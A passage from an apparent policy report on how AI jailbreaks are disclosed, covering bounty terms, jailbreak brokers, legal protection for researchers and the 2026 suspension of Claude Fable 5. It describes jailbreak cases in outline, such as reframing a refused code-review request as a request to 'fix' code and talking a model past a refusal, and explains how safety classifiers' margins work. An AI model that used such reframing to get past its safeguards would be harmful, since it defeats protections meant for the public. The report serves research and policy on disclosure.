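| Who grades reports | OpenAI, by an unpublished rubric | Anthropic, by an unpublished rubric | Anthropic, which has published a draft severity scale |
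| Publication | Only with OpenAI's consent | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Allowed once the finder and Anthropic agree on timing |
| Reporting to other developers | Not clearly allowed | Not clearly allowed | Explicitly allowed |

OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", so it applies to failed attempts as well as successful ones, and to OpenAI's replies. The April announcement promised the $25,000 only to the first person with a universal jailbreak, so most participants could expect a smaller award or none under the same confidentiality terms.

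The hardest term to defend is the one that leaves unclear whether participants may tell other developers about a jailbreak. Suppose a participant in OpenAI's programme finds a jailbreak that also works on Google's models. Google needs to know about it, and telling its safety staff in private would not help an attacker, but doing so may breach the participant's contract. This term can do more harm when a jailbreak works on more models.

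Anthropic also has a bounty that permits publication and, unlike the cyber programme, pays researchers. It covers flaws in the company's code and infrastructure but excludes jailbreaks. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and promises never to restrict them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations.

Anthropic's security policy requires finders to wait for written confirmation before telling anyone that a flaw exists, but sets no deadline for giving that confirmation. CERT/CC stopped vendors from delaying disclosure indefinitely in 2000, when it began publishing flaws after 45 days whether or not the vendor was ready. Anthropic does set timelines for disclosing flaws it finds in other people's software, though it may extend them if a patch is unusually complex to deploy.

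Grading also affects who can speak with authority about a jailbreak. A developer that says its model withstood outside testing has an interest in rating successful attacks as minor, and a finder under an NDA cannot ask the public to judge. Anthropic announced the contest in which someone succeeded as well as the test in which no one did, which is some evidence that developers don't simply bury bad results, though Anthropic decided what to announce in each case.

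Under its public draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic scores each one partly on how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that is already public gets the maximum on that measure, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, because secrecy protects people for a time. But it would be a poor basis for deciding how much to pay, because a finder's cooperation makes the developer's weakness look less severe.

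### Objections to the GPT-5.5 bounty

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, mostly criticised OpenAI's April 2026 bounty. Critics objected that the NDA silenced participants, that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submissions, and that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report a finding. One user was interested in the work but thought that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask".

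This is weak evidence that the terms kept qualified people away, because commenters on a website are not a sample of biosecurity experts and the account comes from two critics of NDAs. OpenAI doubled the reward three months later, perhaps because it had trouble attracting people, but it might equally have wanted more effort on a newer and more capable model.

The usual reply to these objections is that findings about biological and chemical weapons are too dangerous to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this argument. Blocked prompts can also easily be made to work again, so the case for keeping a jailbreak's exact wording secret indefinitely is stronger than the case for keeping the details of a patched software flaw secret.

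But the danger lies in the prompts and the answers, and the NDAs cover much more. A participant could say that a universal jailbreak existed in May and that the developer took four months to block it. That would give an attacker no useful help, but policymakers and the public could learn a good deal from it. The danger also doesn't explain why a finder should need permission to tell a government agency responsible for biological weapons about a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the agreements in practice protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public. They are judging the agreements' effects, and a company's lawyers could have written these broad terms out of ordinary caution.

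The argument that danger justifies secrecy is harder to apply to rejected submissions. OpenAI has less reason to insist on secrecy if it has decided that a submission is not serious, and a finder told to stay silent permanently because the finding is dangerous can reasonably ask why it earned nothing. An independent expert could settle some of these disputes without making the jailbreak public, but neither bounty is known to offer such an appeal.

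Strict terms can also lead researchers to take their findings elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's own warning that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on a black market. Researchers who merely dislike the terms often publish on X instead. A developer that wants to keep dangerous methods from spreading therefore has a practical reason to require no more confidentiality than it needs.

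### Jailbreak buyers and contracted testers

A finder can also sell a jailbreak to someone other than the model's developer. 0DIN, a bounty programme that Mozilla launched in 2024, pays for jailbreaks, prompt injections and training data leaks according to their severity and impact. It adds jailbreaks to a catalogue, runs the whole catalogue against each new model when it is released, and sells a scanner for testing AI systems.

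*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of the jailbreaks in the catalogue worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5. The count for Fable 5 is incomplete because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished testing. Hall, writing for a company that sells such tests, does not say how serious the 11 were or whether Anthropic already knew about them. Even so, the results suggest that Anthropic's safeguards had improved a lot and that old jailbreaks could still be useful against a new model.

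A jailbreak collection can stay useful longer than a broker's stock of software exploits. An exploit loses most of its value when the vendor fixes the flaw and users install the patch. A jailbreak that one developer has blocked may still work on a competitor's model or on the next release, so a buyer can keep using it for testing. The buyer may also prefer to keep it unpublished, because developers could train their models against a public catalogue and customers would have less need for a private one. The Zero Day Initiative has less to gain from permanent secrecy, and it holds vendors to a 120-day deadline.

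Developers usually pay contracted testers for their time, whether or not they find anything, and the contract specifies in advance who may see the results. This is a legitimate arrangement that companies have used with penetration testers for decades. A client would be unlikely to show an outside firm its unreleased systems if the firm could publish whatever it found.

The public hears what the client wants to announce. In November 2026, OpenAI said that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's own defences. The announcement quoted Cathedral's chief executive praising OpenAI for setting "an important example". That work concerns the security of OpenAI's systems rather than jailbreaks in particular, but a firm that tests safeguards has the same incentives. It can praise its client in public at any time, but may lose the next contract if it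 criticises them.

An established reputation helps only a little. Even when Gleave's FAR.AI reports a problem, developers decide when to update their safeguards, whereas an outside finder who sets a deadline has some influence over the timing.

### Evaluators who may publish

Two agreements from late 2026 give paid or privileged insiders much more freedom. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

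OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Transluce, and the AI research groups Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Embedded evaluators such as METR can publish more freely than a stranger who attacks a chatbot through a bounty platform, even though they see a company's most sensitive systems. Developers probably accept this because they want an independent opinion from evaluators, and few outsiders would trust that opinion if the developer could suppress it. A jailbreak submitted for a bounty, however, is just as useful to the developer if nobody else hears of it. METR can therefore ask for publication rights that an individual bounty applicant cannot.

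These rights still have limits. If OpenAI interprets "confidential" broadly, a redaction that looks reasonable on paper could remove a report's most important finding. The agreed scope can also keep evaluators from examining a problem at all. And evaluators need the developer's continued cooperation, which may make them cautious even where the contract doesn't require it. But an evaluator that can publish over the company's objections is in a far stronger position than a contractor who needs its permission.

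### Whether AI skipped the deadline stage

Netscape offered bounties for software flaws five years before the first well-known disclosure deadlines, and brokers were buying flaws while researchers still argued about how long to give vendors. But most large vendors began paying after 2010. By then, it was accepted that a finder who disliked a bounty's terms could refuse them, report the flaw for free and publish when the deadline passed. Vendors therefore had to offer terms that at least some finders preferred to that option.

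Pliny and thousands of others have openly published AI jailbreaks for anyone to use, and they still do. The compromise of a private report with a known publication date mostly failed to develop. Hobbyists seldom notified developers before publishing, and academics who did seldom set a publication date. Anthropic started paying for jailbreaks less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, when there was still no common custom for how much notice a developer should get. Transluce introduced its 60-day policy for universal jailbreaks two years after that first bounty.

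AI developers largely went straight to contracts for the most dangerous jailbreaks, partly because of timing. They could hire HackerOne and copy software vendors' existing private bounties, including the NDAs, a model that did not exist in 2000.

The danger of the findings mattered more. A finder with a universal jailbreak for biological weapons cannot responsibly threaten to publish it in 90 days, and the developer knows this. If that finder refuses the NDA, they can stay silent, look for a personal contact at the company or publish a partial account. None of these puts much pressure on the developer to offer better terms. Finders of less dangerous jailbreaks can publish more freely, but the bounties do not pay for those jailbreaks.

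Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a developer can accept something close to ordinary coordinated disclosure for jailbreaks. Anthropic introduced the programme's terms after the government suspended access to Fable 5, not as a result of bargaining by individual finders.

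## Legal threats and protection for good-faith researchers

A company can sue a researcher who never signed an agreement with it. Software companies have used copyright, trade secret, contract and anti-hacking law against people who wanted to publish flaws, and the cost of a court case can stop researchers from publishing even when they would have won. Jailbreakers have less reason to fear a lawsuit, but an AI developer can close the account they need for their work.

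### Cisco's routers and Boston's tickets

In 2005 Michael Lynn, who worked for the security firm ISS, prepared a talk for the Black Hat conference to show that an attacker could take control of Cisco's routers, the machines that pass traffic between networks. Cisco had already fixed the flaw he used, but many engineers doubted that this kind of attack was possible, and Lynn wanted to prove that it was.

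Cisco and ISS withdrew the talk shortly before the conference, and workers tore Lynn's slides out of the printed proceedings. On 27 July Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the talk anyway. The two companies went to court the same day, and by the next day Lynn had settled, agreeing not to repeat the talk or distribute the material. The FBI investigated, but prosecutors never charged him. Copies of the slides soon appeared online.

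Because of the settlement, no court decided whether Lynn had broken the law. The companies' case depended heavily on his duties to his employer and on their claim to own the information. An outsider with the same finding would have had a stronger legal defence, but perhaps no more money to pay for lawyers.

In 2008, Boston's transit authority sued the three MIT students two days before their DEF CON talk. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, which among other things forbids transmitting information to damage a computer. A judge accepted that a conference talk might count as such a transmission and temporarily barred the students from revealing anything that would help people ride for free. The students cancelled the talk.

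The order kept little secret, because the organisers had already given the audience discs containing the slides, and the authority had put the students' more detailed confidential report in a public court file. Ten days later a second judge let the order lapse because the law probably covered transmissions to computers, not talks to people. The authority dropped the suit that autumn, and the students later agreed to help it improve the system.

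The students won in court but never gave their talk. A weak legal claim can stop a conference presentation, since a temporary order only has to last until the conference is over.

### Three kinds of protection

The first protection came from copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Because software is copyrighted, researchers could break this law by bypassing a lock to examine a program, even if they copied nothing. The arrest of Dmitry Sklyarov in 2001 showed the danger, although prosecutors eventually dropped the charges against him and a jury acquitted his employer.

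Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the DMCA's ban on bypassing digital locks, on the Copyright Office's advice. In 2015 the Librarian granted one for good-faith security research on consumer devices, cars and some medical devices, and in 2018 extended it beyond those products. Petitioners have to show that the ban is hurting, or is likely to hurt, lawful uses of copyrighted works. The standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the harm must be more likely than not (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). An exemption does not protect researchers from other laws, including the CFAA.

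Companies also made their own promises. GitHub, which hosts software projects, promises not to pursue civil or criminal action, or notify the police, over "accidental or good faith violations" of its bug bounty policy. If a report concerns another company's product, GitHub will pass on the substance of the report only after telling the researcher and getting the other company's commitment not to sue.

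A safe-harbour clause is less useful if the company can decide afterwards that the researcher acted in bad faith. HackerOne therefore advises companies not to make that judgement alone and not to withdraw protection retroactively. It introduced its standard clause for security research in 2022 and switches it on by default for new programmes.

The third protection also came in 2022, when the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* calls this a hard-fought victory after years of advocacy. The policy removed the worst fear of many researchers, but it restrains only federal prosecutors, and a later administration could reverse it. It would not have prevented the lawsuits against Lynn, who was sued by companies, or the MIT students, who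 were sued by a transit authority.

### The iPhone exploit lawsuit of 2026

On 18 June 2026, the security company Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an exploit for Apple's A12 and A13 chips. An attacker holding the phone can use the exploit to run code before the operating system starts, according to 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade* (2026). The flaw is in code permanently built into the chip, so Apple cannot remove it with a software update.

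A month later the post was gone. Chawake (2026) reported in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* that a judge had ordered the exploit offline. The manufacturer, Apple, did not bring the lawsuit, and Paradigm Shift said it had coordinated the publication with Apple's security team.

The plaintiff was Magnet Forensics, a Canadian company that, like Paradigm Shift, sells police and other government customers tools for breaking into phones. According to The Star's *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026), Magnet had used the flaw in its own products. It accused Mario Del Gaudio, who had worked on the flaw for months as a Magnet engineer, of breaking his contract and sharing trade secrets with Paradigm Shift. Magnet had sent several letters demanding that the research be taken down. MacRumors' *Lawsuit Filed After Apple's A12 and A13 Chips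 Hit With New Unpatchable* (2026) confirms that Paradigm Shift removed the post after the suit.

The case was therefore about who owned a secret. Magnet complained that publication had alerted Apple and might lead to a fix, which would make the flaw less valuable to Magnet's customers. Coordinated disclosure is supposed to alert vendors so they can fix flaws. The complaint is also a little odd for existing phones, since Apple can't patch their chips, though it might find other ways to make the exploit less useful.

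If Magnet's account is right, it had an ordinary grievance against a former contractor, and a court could reasonably enforce the contract. Phone owners still lost access to research about a flaw in their devices. None of the three protections covers this case, because a promise from Apple or the Justice Department cannot release a researcher from duties to a former client. An AI red-teamer who leaves a testing firm and publishes a jailbreak found there could face a similar suit, even if the model's developer has no objection.

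### Account bans

A researcher who buys a router owns it and can keep testing it even if the manufacturer objects, but testing a hosted AI model requires an account, and the account's terms usually forbid the test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar research. A developer can enforce those terms in minutes by suspending the account, without going to court.

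Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at four companies. They also looked for evidence that each company explained its enforcement decisions to users or let them appeal.

| Company | Known suspensions of researchers | Some explanation given to users | Appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No |
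| Inflection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the most accounts. It repeatedly suspended the account of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, without warning or explanation. Southen and Gary Marcus had published evidence that Midjourney's model reproduced existing images. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

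The paper withholds details of most of the other suspensions to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers cannot tell how many there were or what caused them. Southen's case concerned copyright, not a jailbreak. The paper also describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) later summarised the problem as companies "suspending researchers who report flaws". That somewhat overstates the published evidence, which shows that some researchers lost accounts while doing this work, but not that developers routinely punished people for reporting.

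The threat can change researchers' behaviour even if developers rarely carry it out. The paper reports informal conversations in which its authors and their colleagues described delaying work, sharing findings only with close contacts, and choosing harmless attacks over more serious ones. Some preferred to test Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run without an account. These people had decided to do the research anyway, so their accounts cannot show how many others gave up. But they suggest that the models with the strictest enforcement may get the least outside testing.

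A ban is also likely to hurt an honest researcher more than someone who misuses the model. An academic who tests under their own name may need the same account for several other projects, while someone who wants instructions for a crime can use a false name and switch to another model if banned.

### How likely a lawsuit or prosecution is

Longpre and colleagues identify two US laws that a developer might use in court against a jailbreaker. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits over unauthorised access to a computer, and a developer could argue that a jailbreak uses its model in an unauthorised way. The developer could also argue that the jailbreak bypasses a technical lock in violation of section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Either argument could fail, because a jailbreaker usually has permission to use the model and changes only what the model writes.

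The paper's closest example of such an accusation comes from the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had hacked its model to obtain evidence. OpenAI was defending itself against a large damages claim, so its allegation is weak evidence of how it would treat an academic who reported a jailbreak. But it shows that a developer may call testing "hacking" when the results are used against it.

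Criminal charges seem even less likely, except in the places where it is a crime to deliberately generate certain content, especially images and video, even for a test. A developer's promise not to sue does not make that legal.

The Justice Department's policy may not protect jailbreakers. Its definition of good-faith research covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", and whether a jailbreak is one remains disputed. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance on AI.

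### The proposal for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise good-faith researchers two protections. A legal safe harbour would protect them from lawsuits if they followed the developer's disclosure rules, usually including a 90-day embargo. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts. Longpre and colleagues wanted both to cover every kind of output that a developer's usage policy forbids, since existing promises mostly covered traditional security problems such as breaking into someone else's account.

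They also objected to Meta and Anthropic keeping "sole discretion" to decide who had acted in good faith. A promise with that condition does little to reassure researchers whose findings might embarrass the company.

To protect researchers' accounts from suspension, the paper suggested letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers. Each organisation would have its own access keys and take responsibility for misuse traced to those keys. Meta already had a similar arrangement with the University of Michigan for research on social media data. Developers unwilling to share control over approval could instead offer an independently reviewed appeal and restore accounts they had suspended by mistake.

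After reading a draft of the proposal, and before it was published, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though it remained unclear what that covered. Three members of the team took the argument to policymakers in June 2024. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that developers were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrated flaws. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) summarises a 2025 proposal under which developers would refrain from legal action unless there was evidence that a researcher had broken the rules.

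### The Copyright Office's refusal

Researchers also asked for an exemption from section 1201 to study problems such as bias in generative AI. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Copyright Office on these requests, supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Office, recommended against it, and the request failed in October 2024.

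Perlmutter accepted that trustworthy AI was important but thought lawmakers or another agency might be better placed to act. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she found that the harms researchers described "arise from third-party control of online platforms", not from section 1201. Suzy Wilson, also of the Copyright Office, made the same point in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), adding that the decision was not a judgement on the policy behind the research.

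This reasoning is persuasive about bans, since an exemption from section 1201 would not have stopped Midjourney from closing Southen's account. The refusal also offers jailbreakers some reassurance, because the Office did not see section 1201 as the main obstacle to their work. But a developer could still make a claim under that section, and the researcher would have no exemption to cite.

The U.S. Copyright Office has already begun its next round of exemptions. It invited petitions until 24 August 2026 and issued its proposed rules on 28 October. The resulting exemptions are due to run from October 2027 to October 2030, so researchers will not have one for AI until at least late 2027.

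### What companies now promise

In January, HackerOne (2026) introduced the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith testers from terms of service that would interfere with their research. The company also promises not to sue or report them, even if they bypass technical protections. If someone else sues a tester, the company will help make it known that the tester acted in good faith.

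The statement covers "unintended outcomes" as well as vulnerabilities, so a jailbreak can qualify whether or not it is a security flaw. The tester must try to avoid harm and use the findings mainly to improve safety or security. That might exclude Pliny, who wants fewer restrictions on models. Refusing to reveal a finding without payment may also count as bad faith.

Each company decides whether to adopt the AI clause, whereas the older security clause applies by default. A company that adopts the AI clause does not have to accept jailbreak reports, and the clause does not explicitly promise to keep researchers' accounts open. A company that has waived its terms would have little justification for banning a researcher, but an automated system could still do so, and the clause provides no appeal.

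The largest developers mostly rely on their own rules. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and decides which of them to hire for each project. Anthropic's disclosure policy protects people who test "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability and do no more than is needed to prove it. That limit suits software flaws, which one demonstration can establish. But a researcher has to obtain many forbidden answers to show that a jailbreak is universal, and it is harder to say how many are enough.

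In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described protection for jailbreakers as uncertain. Looking for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies, and a security programme's safe harbour may not apply if the programme excludes jailbreaks. A developer that leaves the protection unclear may also lose advance notice from evaluators such as Transluce.

### Ten state bills

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills on advanced AI from seven states and found no safe harbour for researchers in any of them. The bills, four of which had become law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut, require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report incidents, among other duties. They create no offences or liability for researchers.

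Disclose.io's analysis is mainly about security researchers who use AI to test other systems. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse requests that might come from an attacker, and most of the bills give it no reason to check whether the user has permission to run the test. Disclose.io presents this as an inference and notes that developers were already refusing such requests before the bills existed.

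The definitions of a cyberattack vary by state. A Michigan bill covers one "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", and its definition has no exception for authorised testing. California and several other states focus on models acting without meaningful human oversight. This excludes most work directed by a person but could include an automated scanner. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access that impairs data or a system, so a test with the owner's permission falls outside it.

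These provisions concern disasters far larger than anything an ordinary test would cause. Michigan's threshold is more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and California's is more than 50; in both states, more than $1 billion in damage also qualifies. The worry is that developers will restrict any capability that could in theory contribute to such a disaster, even for legitimate users.

The same pressure could affect jailbreakers. A developer that has told a regulator it monitors for dangerous requests may be quicker to ban an account that makes dozens of them. Even Connecticut's definition would not help, because jailbreakers need permission from the model developer, not from the owner of some other system.

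### Shelter for misusers

Developers have good reason to be careful with these promises, because a tester looking for a weapons jailbreak and a person who wants a weapon may type the same words. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to use jailbreaks for help with explosives and planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. If claiming to be a researcher were enough to keep an account open, such people would claim to be researchers.

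Longpre and colleagues answer that a safe harbour should depend on conduct, which a court or reviewer can judge afterwards. Someone who breaks the law, ignores the disclosure rules or uses the results to cause harm gets no protection. This answer is convincing for a promise not to sue, because misusers who never report anything gain nothing from it and the developer can still sue them.

The argument is less convincing for a promise to keep accounts open. The developer has to decide during the conversation whether to stop a suspicious user, because if it finds bad faith only later, it cannot take back instructions for a chemical weapon. Someone planning misuse could also report one jailbreak to look respectable and keep a second for private use.

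Advance approval reduces this danger because a university would know who its researchers were and could lose its own access if they misused it. But advance approval would exclude many hobbyists, and developers might approve only organisations they expected to be friendly. A fast appeal seems the better compromise for people without an institution. The developer could suspend the account, ask for an explanation, and restore access within days if the user had reported the jailbreak and kept the model's answers private. For weapons jailbreaks, the developer could reasonably require approval before testing and still promise not to sue an outsider who found one and reported it responsibly.

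## How the suspension of Claude Fable 5 changed the cost of publishing a jailbreak

A developer that objects to a researcher's work can close that researcher's account. In June 2026, the US government's response to a jailbreak left every user of Claude Fable 5 without access for more than two weeks. People who find a jailbreak in a leading model now have to consider whether reporting or publishing it could cause everyone else to lose access too.

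### The release and Pliny's first claim

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was open to the public, but classifiers screened its conversations and passed risky requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

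Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before its release. None of them found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

Within about a day, Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. His evidence was screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. He also posted what he said were Anthropic's hidden instructions to the model.

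Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the worst dangers. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

This was a narrow definition of a jailbreak. Refusal training is also a safeguard, so anyone who talks a model out of a refusal has bypassed one, even if the answer is harmless. Three weeks later, Anthropic itself defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and described those reported for Fable 5 so far as "minor". Its disagreement with Pliny therefore seems to have been mostly about severity, which could not be judged from a few screenshots.

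### What Amazon found

Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, were testing Fable 5 that week. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the White House had asked for the tests or Amazon had started them on its own.

Anthropic privately sent the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, formerly of Microsoft, who runs Luta Security. She describes the report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, and believed at the time that she was the only outside expert to have read it. The researchers gave the models open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but agreed when they asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

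Anthropic's description sounds more worrying. Anthropic says Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The two accounts may well describe the same work, because a script that tests a fix often has to try the attack.

Moussouris concluded that this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model that can find flaws, fix them and check the fixes. Kahn (2026) summarised her position slightly differently, reporting that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Kahn's version is easier to defend, because Fable 5 had refused the direct request and the researchers therefore did get help that its safeguards were supposed to block.

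### How a private report led to a government order

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did so that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models. This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon, and it makes the escalation sound almost accidental. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, which is harder to explain as chance.

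Amazon had followed the first rule of coordinated disclosure by telling Anthropic first. But Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent, so Anthropic had even less time than Tavis Ormandy gave Microsoft in 2010. Still, Amazon did not clearly break the usual rules, because an embargo mainly restricts what a finder tells the public, and Jassy privately called a government official.

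On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary. Lutnick required government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. US export rules count giving a foreign national access within the United States as an export, so the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone.

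These events are well documented, since Bloomberg News obtained a copy of the letter and Anthropic itself announced the shutdown. People dispute what happened in the hours before the letter, and most of them spoke anonymously to Axios or to Herrera and Nolan.

| Point in dispute | Anthropic and people close to it | Officials and people close to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Anthropic had told the government about the release several times without hearing an objection. The threat came in a 1 pm call that gave it 90 minutes to act. | Officials had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. |
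| Danger | The jailbreak was simple, and other public models could do the same things. | The jailbreak gave access to dangerous cyber capabilities. |
| Anthropic's conduct | The company explained its findings and thought there had been a misunderstanding. | The company was overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the jailbreak or pausing access. |

The order probably had other reasons besides the jailbreak. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that officials lost trust in Anthropic when it added about 50 organisations to an approved list for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. By that account, the National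 Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Senator Mark Warner asked whether objective security concerns or "something else" lay behind the order, CyberScoop reported. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme caution about national security, according to a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. If the quarrel with Anthropic was decisive, the same jailbreak in a competitor's model might have led only to a phone call.

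### Anthropic's tests and the government's

Anthropic tried the tasks from the Amazon report on other models. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the one exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

Anthropic stood to gain a lot from this result. It had recently raised money at a $965 billion valuation and filed to go public, and it needed its best product back on sale. The result also implied that competitors' models were no safer. Anthropic chose the models and ran the tests itself. But its claim was specific, and the government had the report and could have repeated the tests on the same public models.

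The tests also cover only the answers Amazon's researchers obtained. They suggest that those answers gave an attacker little help, but they can't show how much more someone might have got from Fable 5 by developing the same approach. Officials who knew what Mythos could do had some reason to worry about that.

Anthropic considered Amazon's finding a minor jailbreak, a judgement that depends on how its classifiers work. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching code for vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, in case a few are not. Anthropic calls this band the "safety margin" and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer requests in the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, but not clearly harmful ones. A more serious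 one unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of them.

A wide margin is a sensible precaution, but outsiders cannot see where it ends. A developer can always say that a successful jailbreak only reached the margin, and has an incentive to do so. In this case Moussouris agreed that the work was routine defence. Anthropic chose her to read the report, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and later criticised Anthropic's new safeguards. Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the controls, but by her account they had not read the report, so their support is weak evidence of how dangerous the jailbreak was.

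According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the changes and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported their view accurately, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards on a model that the department had just restricted. But their general opinion of the safeguards does not establish how serious Amazon's jailbreak was.

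### An order without a published standard

The Commerce Department did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the most likely basis as a 2018 law that lets the department privately inform a company that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters about selling computer chips to particular customers in China, but it had never used one to cut off every foreign national.

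Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress did not design these powers for models that people use over the internet. Just Security urged the department to explain what the threat was, what would remove it, and whether other developers' models might face the same restrictions.

Without a public rule for when the government will act, neither developers nor researchers can predict what a finding will lead to. Such a rule would not help attackers, unlike the jailbreak's details, which there was good reason to keep private while Anthropic worked on a fix. The closest thing to a rule came from an unnamed official, who told Axios that anything at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. This standard is based on a model's capability, so researchers cannot use it to judge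 which jailbreaks matter.

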